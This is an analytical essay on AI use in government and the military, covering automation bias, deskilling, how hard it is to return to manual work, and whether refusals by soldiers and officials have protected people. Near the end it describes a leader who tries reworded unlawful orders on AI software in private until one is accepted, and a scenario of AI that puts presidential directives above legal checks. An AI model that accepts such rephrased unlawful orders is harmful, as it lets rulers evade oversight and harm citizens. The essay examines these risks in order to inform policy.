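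The Pentagon's use of AI to manage secret information is at an earlier stage. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, describes an October plan to use AI in classifying and declassifying documents. Officials justified the plan by citing the "dysfunction" of existing procedures. The program is only a pilot, but other controls depend on which documents are classified. If the software wrongly marks a report on a failed weapon as secret, journalists won't see it or know to ask for it.

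Chinese courts have used AI for longer than most. Their software searches for similar cases, drafts documents and warns judges when a proposed sentence is unusual. In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court said that AI may not replace judges and that its output is only reference material, which a judge may ignore. Yet that July the *South China Morning Post* had reported that judges had to consult the system on every case and explain in writing if they rejected its recommendation. These can both be true, because a judge can be free to reject a recommendation and still have to explain why. But a judge with 300 cases and no spare time has a reason to agree, since only rejections require an explanation. The explanations could also help a higher court find out where the software goes wrong.

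The most complete delegation to machines in ordinary government is in German income tax assessment. Since 2017, tax offices have been able to assess a return entirely by machine when nothing in it needs human attention, and nobody reviews the result before it goes out. A taxpayer can force an official to look by writing an explanation in a particular box on the form, and has a month to object after receiving the assessment. Most of this automation uses fixed rules rather than the methods behind chatbots. It works tolerably well partly because the taxpayer has the figures needed to spot a mistake.

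### Who decides, and how long they have

The table below leaves out systems that governments have only announced, such as Diella's role in awarding contracts. The step listed for each system is the highest that public information seems to justify.

| Function | System | Step | Formal decision-maker | Time for review | Means of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defending ships | Phalanx in automatic mode | Decision with a human veto | Commander | Seconds | Operator can stop firing; none after a hit |
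| Choosing targets in Gaza | Lavender | Recommendation, usually accepted (disputed by Israel) | Intelligence officer | About 20 seconds, by officers' accounts | None after a strike |
| Drone strikes in Ukraine | Piloted drones with target recognition | Advice | Commander | Until the strike, or until the link fails | None after a strike |
| Police reports | Draft One | Recommendation | Officer who signs | No fixed limit | Correction, or challenge in court |
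| Finding wanted people in London | Live facial recognition | Advice | Officer at the scene | Usually minutes | Release and complaint |
| Checking immigration status | Mobile Fortify | Recommendation, reportedly treated as final | Immigration officer | The length of the stop | A judge, possibly after detention |
| Approving Medicare treatment | AI-assisted review in six states | Recommendation | Clinician, for refusals | Days | New request or appeal |
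| Sentencing in China | Case comparison and warnings | Recommendation | Judge | Until judgment | Appeal |
| German income tax | Automated assessment | Decision nobody reviews | Tax office | None beforehand | Objection within a month |

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that adoption would be slowest where errors have serious consequences. Their prediction mostly holds for decisions that nobody reviews. The German tax office can correct its mistakes with a refund, and the older naval guns shoot at missiles. Even in Ukraine, where both armies have strong reasons to adopt AI quickly, hitting one target still takes several people. As of the end of 2026, the public record shows no police force or welfare ministry run by AI.

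Their argument is weaker if the question is how much AI influences serious decisions. Lavender, if the officers described it accurately, helped choose people to kill within weeks of the start of a war. Mobile Fortify went into use on the streets without the long testing that a careful hospital would require of a new diagnostic tool. Neither institution had to redesign itself around AI first. Each kept the officer who approves the decision and gave him less time or less reason to disagree. That is much quicker to arrange than full automation, and a count of fully automated decisions would not include it.

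Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their analysis, so its use in Gaza and Ukraine does not refute them. The immigration app is a fairer test, and it suggests that a government can move quickly when the people harmed by mistakes have little political power. Secrecy also makes it hard to be confident, because the public might not know if the Pentagon had approved a dozen autonomous weapons since 2023.

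The Autonomous Warfare Command will be a better test of the slowest stage in their account, in which an organisation rebuilds itself around a technology. Hegseth's officials plan to have it ready to operate a year and a day after announcing it. But a headquarters can open on time without changing how anyone fights, so the measure after October 2027 will be how many people it still takes to launch a strike.

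## Whether supervisors keep real control of work they have delegated

Choosing military targets already takes far fewer people than it once did. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American cell that picked urgent targets needed more than 2,000 support staff. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the army's 18th Airborne Corps achieved comparable performance with 20 people using the Maven Smart System. A commander using Maven can still reject any target, but if she stops trusting the software altogether, she has 20 people for a job that used to take more than 2,000.

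To keep real control of delegated work, supervisors need a workable way of doing the job without the machine. They also need time to review its decisions, some information from other sources, the skill to judge its proposals and the authority to overrule it. An official in a benefit office who lacks any of these can still sign off on the machine's decisions.

| What the official needs | How she can lack it and still sign |
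|---|---|
| Time | 50 officials review 400,000 claims a year, so each has 12 minutes for a file that used to take four hours |
| Information | She sees only the software's summary, which leaves out a psychiatrist's letter |
| Skill | She joined after the software arrived and has never decided a claim herself |
| Authority | She may overrule a refusal only if her manager agrees in writing |
| A workable alternative | Nobody can process the claim by hand, so overruling the software leaves the claimant waiting for a year |

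Officials can correct a wrong refusal only if all five conditions hold for that claim. If each condition held 90% of the time, independently of the others, officials would correct only 59% of wrong refusals (0.9⁵). In practice the failures probably cluster, since a rushed office is often badly trained too, in which case the figure would be between 59% and 90%.

### How often people follow a machine that is wrong

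The best-known experiments on automation bias among civil servants found that people were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert, contrary to what many expected. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports the three experiments, which took place in the Netherlands. Participants were given a prediction that other evidence called into question, and were told that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. The result held for the 1,345 civil servants in the last experiment, but they may have been unusually alert, because a scandal had just broken over the Dutch tax authority's use of an algorithm in wrongly accusing parents of benefit fraud. The experiments also don't show whether people follow both algorithms and experts too readily.

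Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a military task in which they had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. They then received advice said to come from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answers. After AI advice, people who knew least about AI changed their answers 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a middling background in AI and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge may therefore make people more deferential. But the advice was right or wrong at random, and these figures count every change, including the sensible ones.

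In May 2025 Kahn and her colleagues repeated the test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. This time they looked separately at rounds in which the AI was wrong and the picture was clear enough to show the mistake. After adjusting for sex, age, practice scores and attitudes to AI, they estimated that in these rounds the public switched to the wrong answer 18.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 15.0–21.3%) and the cadets 8.3% (4.4–12.1%). Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between them.

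This result is encouraging for the view that training can make supervision work, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show training was the cause. The public answered in 2022, three years before the cadets, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. The public also got only 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, against 77% for the cadets, and people who know they are guessing have good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores does not remove this problem, because five rounds measure skill too roughly. Both experiments also used scripted advice, so they cannot show how people respond to a chatbot that argues for its answer.

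People also reject correct advice from AI. The cadets were no better than the public at switching to it, though Kahn and colleagues could not tell whether people who failed to switch distrusted the AI or were confident in their first answer. The researchers also cite the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

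Specialists doing their own jobs seem to be better reviewers than people recruited online. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found no bias gave specialists tasks from their own work, and the studies of this kind that did find bias found much less of it. That should reassure a department with experienced caseworkers, although participants in an experiment know that somebody will look at their answers. The effort required also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels and corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. A rule that officials must give reasons only when they disagree with the system, like the one reported in Chinese courts,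 would probably have the same effect.

A more accurate machine can also make its supervisor worse at catching errors. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more errors from relying too much on automation when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Claimants might still benefit. If the software's error rate falls from 5% to 1% of claims, and the share of errors that officials catch falls from 60% to 20%, uncorrected errors fall from 2% of claims to 0.8%. But those officials would be a poor safeguard if the next version of the software made more errors.

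Weak control sometimes stems from commanders' decisions or official procedures rather than from the operator. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that officers checked targets in Gaza within seconds were probably wrong. They think the use of the Lavender targeting algorithm reflected how much uncertainty commanders were willing to accept. If procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, training staff to be sceptical will achieve little.

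### When oversight makes a bad system acceptable

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, drew a harsher conclusion from the research on human review. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require. He also argued that requiring oversight does harm, because it makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt and lets the agency and its supplier blame the official who signed off when the system fails.

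Suppose caseworkers wrongly refuse benefits to 4,000 people a year, and a new system would wrongly refuse 8,000. The legislature accepts the system only because the department promises that an official will sign every refusal. The officials catch 30% of the mistakes, so 5,600 people are still wrongly refused. Review prevents 2,400 wrongful refusals a year, but 1,600 more people are wrongly refused than when caseworkers made the decisions.

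Green would require an agency to show in advance that an algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then decide whether the agency may use the algorithm.

Defenders of oversight rules can accept much of this and still want the rules. Where the software is already in use, those 2,400 people would lose their benefits if review ended. A named official gives a claimant someone to question in court, and the SCHUFA ruling showed that judges need not accept a signature as proof that the official made the decision. The law can also require more than a signature. Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, organisations will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This would address skill and authority, at least formally, but the Act sets no maximum caseload and does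 not require a department to keep a way of working without the machine.

I think these answers justify keeping review in offices that already depend on software.

 They are weaker as a reason to install new software, because Green's example turns on a promise that nobody had tested.

Heidelberg (2026) argues in *Nobody's Decision* that AI grew out of a long effort to perfect bureaucracy. Modern societies wanted more order than human minds could supply, and Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, also studied how organisations make decisions. People now hope to restrain AI through transparency, accountability and regulation, but the wish to improve these helped to produce it. Heidelberg therefore calls the problem of controlling AI "iatrogenic", a medical term for illness caused by treatment. He concludes that controlling AI will itself require AI, and asks who will control that AI.

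Hannah Arendt described bureaucracy as "rule by Nobody", and a wrongly refused claim might fit that description. The caseworker signed the refusal because the software recommended it. An engineer had set the software's threshold to meet the department's target. The minister chose the target but never heard of the claimant, and the supplier trained the model without knowing how the department would use it. Each can truthfully say that somebody else decided. Paper bureaucracies also produce decisions like this, but a claimant could usually find one official who had read the file.

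Heidelberg offers no policy programme because he thinks the desire for technical solutions contributes to the problem. He may be too pessimistic about using machines to check machines. A simple program can count refusals by district and leave the judgement to whoever reads the count, although that person must know what a wrong refusal looks like.

### What happens to skills that people stop using

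Deskilling is easier to measure in medicine than in government, but the evidence is thin even in medicine. An October 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations that doctors did without the software in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). At the earlier rate, doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

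Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the 19 doctors had 28 years' experience on average. But the study only compares one period with another, so something else may have changed between them, and the 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Zhou also notes that the study leaves out how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can greatly affect what they find. Men, who were more likely to have adenomas, made up more of the later patients, which makes the fall harder to explain away. Doctors still found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, though.

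Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, suggested that doctors with reliable software might search less closely for growths and attend more to other parts of the examination. They saw no harm in that as long as hospitals preserved the skills doctors need when the software fails. Budzyń and colleagues, in a reply printed with the letter, called their own study "hypothesis-generating".

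Two other studies found no such fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

| Examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
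| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results changed significantly. However, the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, so the study could have missed a real loss. It also left out smaller polyps. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises a three-year Japanese study of 53 doctors. Those who had been good at finding adenomas got better at finding them unaided, and the rest did not change significantly. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* finds this reassuring, but notes that the study covered a single centre and that developers of the software helped to run it.

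The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they examined others without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the software is gone, which would help a department that had to switch its system off.

But all these doctors still did the colonoscopies themselves, and the software only pointed things out. A caseworker who just approves a machine's proposals gives up much more of her job, possibly for years, so the medical studies may understate how much skill a benefit office would lose. New staff may never learn the skill. In *AI's Real Danger Is What It Does Well*, Šucha (2026), who used to run the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, argues that AI first replaces the junior posts where people learn the judgement they will need as senior officials. He adds that the department will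 not notice this loss, because its output stays good.

### How long a return to manual work would take

The benefit office that stopped hiring lost 8% of its 1,000 caseworkers a year. If it lost 10% a year instead, it would have about 590 left after five years. If each can decide 400 claims a year by hand, they can decide 236,000 of the 400,000 that arrive, leaving 164,000 people still waiting at the end of the first year.

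If people keep leaving at the same rate during the two years of training, the department has to hire about 645 recruits, rather than 410, to get back to 1,000 staff. Only 478 of the existing 590 will still be there when the training ends, along with some 522 of the recruits. If each caseworker can train two recruits at a time, more than half of the existing staff will be teaching, which makes the backlog grow faster.

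This assumes that all 590 can still decide a claim. If only 100 can, because the others have spent five years approving proposals, there are too few teachers.

| Years after the decision to return | Able to decide claims, if all 590 kept their skill | Able to decide claims, if only 100 did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 590 | 100 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 243 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 590 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Caseworkers who are out of practice would relearn faster than recruits would learn, so six years is probably an overestimate. But even two years would be a long wait for someone whose payments have stopped.

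In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a similar process across a whole economy, which they call self-reinforcing dependence. AI makes work so fast and complicated that only more AI can manage it. People then lose the skills to take over, and switching the systems off becomes as disruptive as switching off a power grid. Armed forces also cannot give up the systems without being outmatched. Wang is the Meta executive who spoke out against a "handover" in November 2026.

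They offer no data for this, and calling the later stage "irreversible" goes further than the staffing example. In that example, recovery is slow and expensive but possible as long as some skilled people remain and somebody will pay for the training, which Sahoo doubts. In a simulation in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 with safeguards such as a way to contest decisions. These timescales depend on the assumptions Sahoo built into the model, so they are very weak evidence about any real government.

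### Keeping the ability to take over

The simplest remedy is practice. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule periods with the AI off, in simulation or routine work, and to audit doctors' performance separately with and without it. Šucha points out that airlines already keep pilots flying by hand. A benefit office could work without its software for one day a month, which would take about 5% of its working time. The drill would also reveal practical problems, such as a form that no longer exists. But a one-day drill each month cannot show whether the office would cope without the software for half a year.

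Keeping staff to do part of the work by hand would be a better test. If caseworkers decided a tenth of the 400,000 claims at $50 each, it would take 100 of them and cost $2 million a year, about a seventh of the $14.6 million the finance ministry hoped to save in the earlier example. The department could give the work to the same 100 people permanently, but the other 490 would fall out of practice. Or all 590 could take turns, each working by hand for about two months a year. If the loss of skill in Poland came from switching between aided and unaided work, one long turn might be better than many short ones, though nobody has tested this on caseworkers.

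Practising on real cases does harm where the machine is better than people. In the earlier ambulance example, handling a tenth of the calls by hand would cause about 150 more deaths a year, so dispatchers should practise on recorded calls instead.

Planted errors test whether supervisors are paying attention. Airport security services already insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. A benefit office could slip wrong refusals into its officials' queues and withdraw them before they reached claimants. Five a year for each of 590 officials would give 2,950 tests, enough to estimate the office's detection rate to within about two percentage points. Five tests would be far too few to judge any one official. Officials who know about the tests also have a reason to keep looking. But the testers can only plant the kinds of mistake they have thought of.

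Šucha would measure the loss directly with a "dependency index", which tracks the gap between what an institution's people can do with its systems and without them. The gap alone could mislead, because it can grow even when nobody has lost any skill. If officials get 90% of test claims right with the software and 85% without it, the gap is five points. It would grow to 11 if better software raised the first figure to 96%, or if staff lost skill and the second figure fell to 79%. The department should therefore publish both figures, along with the number of claims its staff could decide in a week without the software, because 50 excellent caseworkers could not handle the workload of 1,000.

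Somebody outside the department should choose who takes the test, or managers will send their best people. Šucha observes that no manager is held responsible for whether an institution could still work without its systems in five years, so a poor result might not stop anyone from being promoted. Sahoo proposes constitutionally protected budgets for institutions that do long-term work. Giving the money for practice the same protection would make it harder for a finance ministry to cut that money, but also harder to spend it on anything more useful.

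These remedies cannot make people able to do a job they were never fast enough to do. Ten air-defence operators could practise every week and still stop only 30 of the 90 drones attacking the port. But their commander can practise deciding when to switch on automatic fire, over what area and for how long, and those decisions will matter more than the operators' aim.

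## Whether the power of soldiers and officials to refuse has protected people

Practice without the machine helps a commander catch its mistakes, but it doesn't protect a crowd when the machine works perfectly and the order is to shoot. Kulveit and colleagues see two protections in a government's reliance on human soldiers and police. The soldiers and police may refuse orders, and the government has to avoid doing too much harm to the part of the population that supplies them. Even a totalitarian state, Kulveit and colleagues note, needs people in its security forces. History gives some support to both claims, but a great many people have also obeyed their orders.

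### How one refusal leads to others

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of how a crowd turns into a riot, and it applies equally well to a police company. Suppose a commander orders 100 officers to fire on protesters. One officer will refuse whatever the others do, a second will refuse if he sees one colleague refuse, a third if he sees two, and so on up to the last, who needs to see 99. All 100 refuse. But if the second officer instead needs to see two refusals, only the first officer refuses and the other 99 obey.

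The two companies are almost identical, and their commander could not tell beforehand which would obey. This uncertainty may keep a leader from giving the order. Decisions not to give an order rarely leave a record, so a count of refusals leaves them out.

As in coups, security forces facing an uprising decide whether to obey partly by who seems likely to win, according to *Does Security Force Fragmentation Make Defections More or Less Likely?*, Peace Science Digest's summary of research by Christoph Dworschak. Refusal therefore spreads most easily when a government already looks weak. A government that wants to look strong has good reason to remove the first refuser before others hear about him.

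### Four times people held back

On 9 October 1989, a month before the Berlin Wall opened, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against East Germany's communist government. The government had around 8,000 police, soldiers and factory militiamen ready, but some of the militiamen stayed at home. Three local party officials joined the conductor Kurt Masur in an appeal for calm, which loudspeakers broadcast across the city. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting party chief in the district, telephoned Berlin for instructions, got no clear answer in time and let the police pull back. Nobody gave an order to shoot, so nobody had to refuse one. The size of the crowd mattered at least as much as anyone's conscience, but an official still had to decide not to risk a massacre.

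Refusal probably mattered more in Moscow in August 1991. Hardliners had detained the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, and sent tanks into the city. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, was holding out in its parliament building, and Alpha, an elite unit of the security service, was to lead an assault on it. Alpha's officers saw the crowds outside, judged that hundreds might die and would not go in, though accounts differ on whether they received a final order. The defence minister withdrew the troops the next day, and the coup collapsed. But seven months earlier the same unit had stormed the television tower in Vilnius, in an operation in which 14 civilians died. And in October 1993 the army hesitated but then shelled the Moscow parliament on Yeltsin's orders.

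In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when a new satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar had picked up nothing. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the alarm. Petrov did not refuse an order. He could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have spotted the mistake without him, so nobody knows whether he prevented a war.

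In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, which had the constitutional power to end it. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun later testified that he was ordered to drag legislators out, and that he told the units following him to stop short of a bridge on the way. Other soldiers moved slowly while parliamentary staff piled furniture against the doors. The soldiers' slowness gave legislators time to vote, and about two and a half hours after the declaration, the 190 who had got in ended martial law by a unanimous vote. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it credited the citizens who resisted and the half-hearted way soldiers and police had carried out their duties.

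In these cases, people stalled, asked for clearer instructions or stayed at home, and open mutiny played little part. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, found the same pattern more widely. Nonviolent protest makes security forces more likely to shirk, criticise the government or withdraw their support, while desertion and changing sides are more common when the opposition is violent. Shirking is safer than mutiny because a soldier who is slow to obey can say he misunderstood the order.

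### When people obeyed

In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Group Army against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities removed and later imprisoned him. His army went in under other officers and did some of the worst killing. The leadership had also brought in units from distant provinces, whose soldiers had few ties to the city. Estimates of the death toll range from several hundred to several thousand.

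Bahrain's Sunni Muslim rulers have gone further by recruiting Sunni police from Pakistan and other countries to control a mostly Shia population. During mass protests in March 2011, they also called in Saudi troops and Emirati police. A government that recruits abroad can harm its own citizens without harming the families of its police, which removes the second protection that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

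A ruler can also choose his men for their personal loyalty. *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* finds that security forces tied personally to a dictator are more likely to repress protests, and that people are less likely to start a major nonviolent uprising when they face such forces. But such precautions can backfire: Dahl (2016), in *Military Defection*, found that forces were more likely to defect where the ruler had used a broad range of methods to protect himself from a coup. This may help explain why regimes that look extremely stable can collapse quickly.

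How much one refusal achieves depends on how many people the ruler needs. Suppose a ruler has ten army units, each with a 20% chance of refusing, independently of the others. If he needs all ten, he gets them only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If he needs just one, he is almost certain to find one that obeys. Even if each unit had an 80% chance of refusing, all ten would refuse only 11% of the time. Real refusals are not independent, because one can encourage others. But Xu's refusal failed in roughly this way, since the leadership had plenty of other officers and soldiers to turn to.

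Often hardly anyone refuses. In July 1942 Major Wilhelm Trapp told about 500 German reserve policemen that they had to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village, and offered to excuse older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward, as Christopher Browning recounts in *Ordinary Men* (1992). Others dropped out during the day, but the battalion killed at least 1,500 people. Fear of punishment does not explain this well, because Trapp had just told the men they could decline.

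Unarmed officials have been just as compliant. Under German occupation, nearly all Dutch civil servants signed a form declaring whether they were Jewish, and a Dutch official, Jacob Lentz, designed an identity card that was very hard to forge. About 102,000 of the roughly 140,000 Jews in the Netherlands died. An official filling in a register does not see a crowd, and each form seems too minor to refuse. The caseworker who signs wrongful denials is in a similar position.

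Soldiers who can refuse to obey a ruler can also remove one, and they may still obey orders to fire on civilians. openDemocracy reports that as early as February 2013, senior Egyptian officers were asking liberal opposition groups whether they would approve of the army ousting Mohamed Morsi, the elected president. The army removed him that July. The next month, security forces obeyed an order to fire on his supporters while clearing their protest camp in Cairo, killing at least 817 people by Human Rights Watch's count.

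### Defection and the success of protest

Individual cases cannot show how often refusal matters, so political scientists have studied large sets of cases. In their 2008 article *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth examined 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, mostly to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede. They counted a defection only when security forces failed, on a large scale, to carry out orders. They did not count a few soldiers deserting or civil servants changing sides.

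| Campaigns | Number analysed | How much defections multiplied the odds of success against failure |
|---|---|---|
| All that faced a violent crackdown | 234 | 4.4 |
| Nonviolent | 94 | 46.5 |
| Violent | 173 | 2.1 (not statistically significant) |

The article says the middle figure means success is 46 times more likely with defections, but the figure multiplies the odds of success, not the probability. Leaving partial success aside, if a nonviolent campaign had a one in three chance of success without defections, it would have about a 96% chance with them, which is nearly three times as high.

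Stephan and Chenoweth's study does not show that defections caused campaigns to succeed. They say its design cannot establish causes because it does not account for the order of events. Soldiers who join the likely winner will defect most often from governments that are already falling. Only 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns involved defections by soldiers or police. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that in the others, civilians and bureaucrats sometimes changed sides instead, as in many of the 1989 revolutions. This fits Leipzig, where much of the restraint came from party officials.

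Chenoweth and Stephan expanded the article into a book, *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), and the data have since become controversial. E-IR's review of the book quotes its finding that defections raise the probability of success by 60%. In April 2026 Chenoweth and Stephan posted an erratum and 13 pages of corrected tables, so the book's figures need checking against these. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, report that the book misstated some results and that others change under modest and reasonable changes to the statistical model. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, found that adding a single failed nonviolent campaign would, on average, overturn the book's main result.

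These critics dispute whether nonviolent campaigns do better than violent ones, which is a separate question from whether defections help. But Dworschak makes a point that matters for both questions: historians tend to record nonviolent movements that grew large and miss those that failed early. An earlier critic, Fabrice Lehoucq, found 13 South American campaigns missing from the data. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those succeeded. Some missing campaigns probably ended almost immediately because the police obeyed orders. Adding them would make the link between defection and success look stronger, since they had neither, but it would also make defection, and the protection it offers, look rarer than the current data suggest.

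*Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset on disloyalty itself, which may provide better evidence. The data end just before Chinese police began buying facial recognition in large quantities, so they cannot show whether those purchases affected disloyalty.

### Oil money and the need for taxpayers

People can also refuse by withholding taxes, and researchers have studied oil states to see whether democracy weakens when governments depend less on those taxes. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, after allowing for income and other differences. He found some evidence that their governments used the oil money to keep taxes low, buy support and pay for stronger security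 forces.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that oil-rich countries might be undemocratic for reasons that predate oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, was not moving towards democracy when oil was discovered there. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they followed individual countries over time, in some cases back to 1800, and asked whether each became less democratic as it grew more dependent on oil and minerals. They found no such effect over the long run and, if anything, a slight effect towards democracy.

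Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014), where they used Haber and Menaldo's own data to argue that oil began to hinder transitions to democracy only after the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the profit, so a country could produce a lot of oil without its government becoming rich. Many governments then nationalised the industry and collected the money themselves. This is a plausible reason to expect a change then, although a researcher who divides history into periods after seeing the results can often find one that fits a theory.

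Oil money has probably helped some dictators stay in power since the 1970s, but there is much less reason to think it destroys established democracies. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is. A rich democracy whose government revenue shifted from wages to AI companies would start out more like Norway than Saudi Arabia.

However, oil removes only a state's need to tax its people. Kuwait can do without income tax, but it still needs soldiers, police and clerks, and it employs a large share of its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues note that rentier states use their wealth to keep elites and the military loyal. No oil state has been able to replace its soldiers as well, but a government that did would not have to spend that money.

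### Facial recognition and protest in China

China offers more direct evidence that technology can reduce a government's need for consent. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with records of nearly three million government contracts. They found that local police bought more facial-recognition AI in the three months after unrest.

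It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Places with more unrest buy more of the technology, so a simple comparison might make facial recognition appear to cause protest. Beraja and colleagues instead used weather to predict unrest. They used a statistical procedure to select the conditions that made local unrest more likely, from 18 measures such as rain, thunder and visibility, combined with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. Then they checked whether the same weather led to less unrest where the police already had more AI.

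An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely places differ) in police AI weakened the effect of protest-friendly weather by about a quarter. In the simplest version of the analysis, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly no reduction to a reduction of about half. AI together with high-resolution cameras weakened the effect by at least half, while cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, also made no clear difference, which suggests that the police systems mattered and not just well-run local government.

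Beraja and colleagues also found that police forces hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. They do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI. Their measure of unrest depends on news reports, which the state can censor, though they give reasons to think it usually doesn't censor reports of local incidents.

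The study measures protest and hiring, not obedience, so it cannot show that AI made any police officer more willing to hurt people. But it suggests that AI may make officers' willingness matter less. If police prevent a protest by identifying the organisers and visiting them at home beforehand, nobody has to order officers to fire on a crowd. The few officers who make those visits also have much less reason to refuse than a company facing 70,000 people.

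In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), Xu Xu studied an earlier Chinese surveillance programme county by county and found that it led to more arrests of political activists and less spending on public services. A government that cannot tell who opposes it has to keep everyone fairly content, but once it can, arresting a few people may be cheaper than funding those services.

### Whether machines would refuse more reliably

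At Józefów, about 2.4% of the men accepted the offer not to shoot. An AI police system that refused unlawful killings even half the time would do far better, and fear of looking weak in front of colleagues would not influence it. Forethought expects considerable pressure for military and government AI to follow the law, not just leaders' orders.

The four cases in which people held back are less encouraging.

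| Case | What people held back from | What a machine bound by law would have had to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Leipzig, 1989 | Breaking up a march | Very little, since East German law was on the government's side |
| Moscow, 1991 | Storming a parliament | Who was lawfully president, with Gorbachev detained and his deputy claiming the office |
| Soviet early warning, 1983 | Reporting an attack | Nothing legal; it needed to doubt its own data |
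| Seoul, 2024 | Dragging out legislators | Whether a president may stop a vote that the constitution allows |

Fixed legal limits would clearly have helped only in Seoul. In Leipzig they would have made things worse, because the march was illegal and a machine that followed the law would have dispersed it. Developers could add a rule against using force on peaceful crowds even when the law allowed it, but the East German government would not have bought a system with that rule.

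A leader can also find out in advance what a machine will do. A general who asks his colonels whether they would arrest the parliament risks one of them reporting him. With a copy of the software, he can test the order in private as often as he likes. If the system refuses an unlawful order 95% of the time and he tries ten different wordings, there is a 40% chance that it will accept at least one, assuming the attempts are independent. He can then send the wording that worked to every machine at once.

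This also stops one refusal from leading to others. A soldier's colleagues see him refuse, but when software refuses in private, nobody outside learns of it unless the system reports the order to them. A machine that refused and reported would restore some of the leader's uncertainty, provided he could not switch off the reporting during his tests.

Human refusal may therefore matter most while governments are still installing the machines. In one scenario that Forethought describes, a popular president replaces officials with AI that puts presidential directives first and makes only minimal checks that they are legal. Officials resign in protest, but the president goes ahead. Because AI can do their work, their resignations no longer leave ministries short of staff, and the president doesn't have to dismiss them.

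### States that need almost no staff

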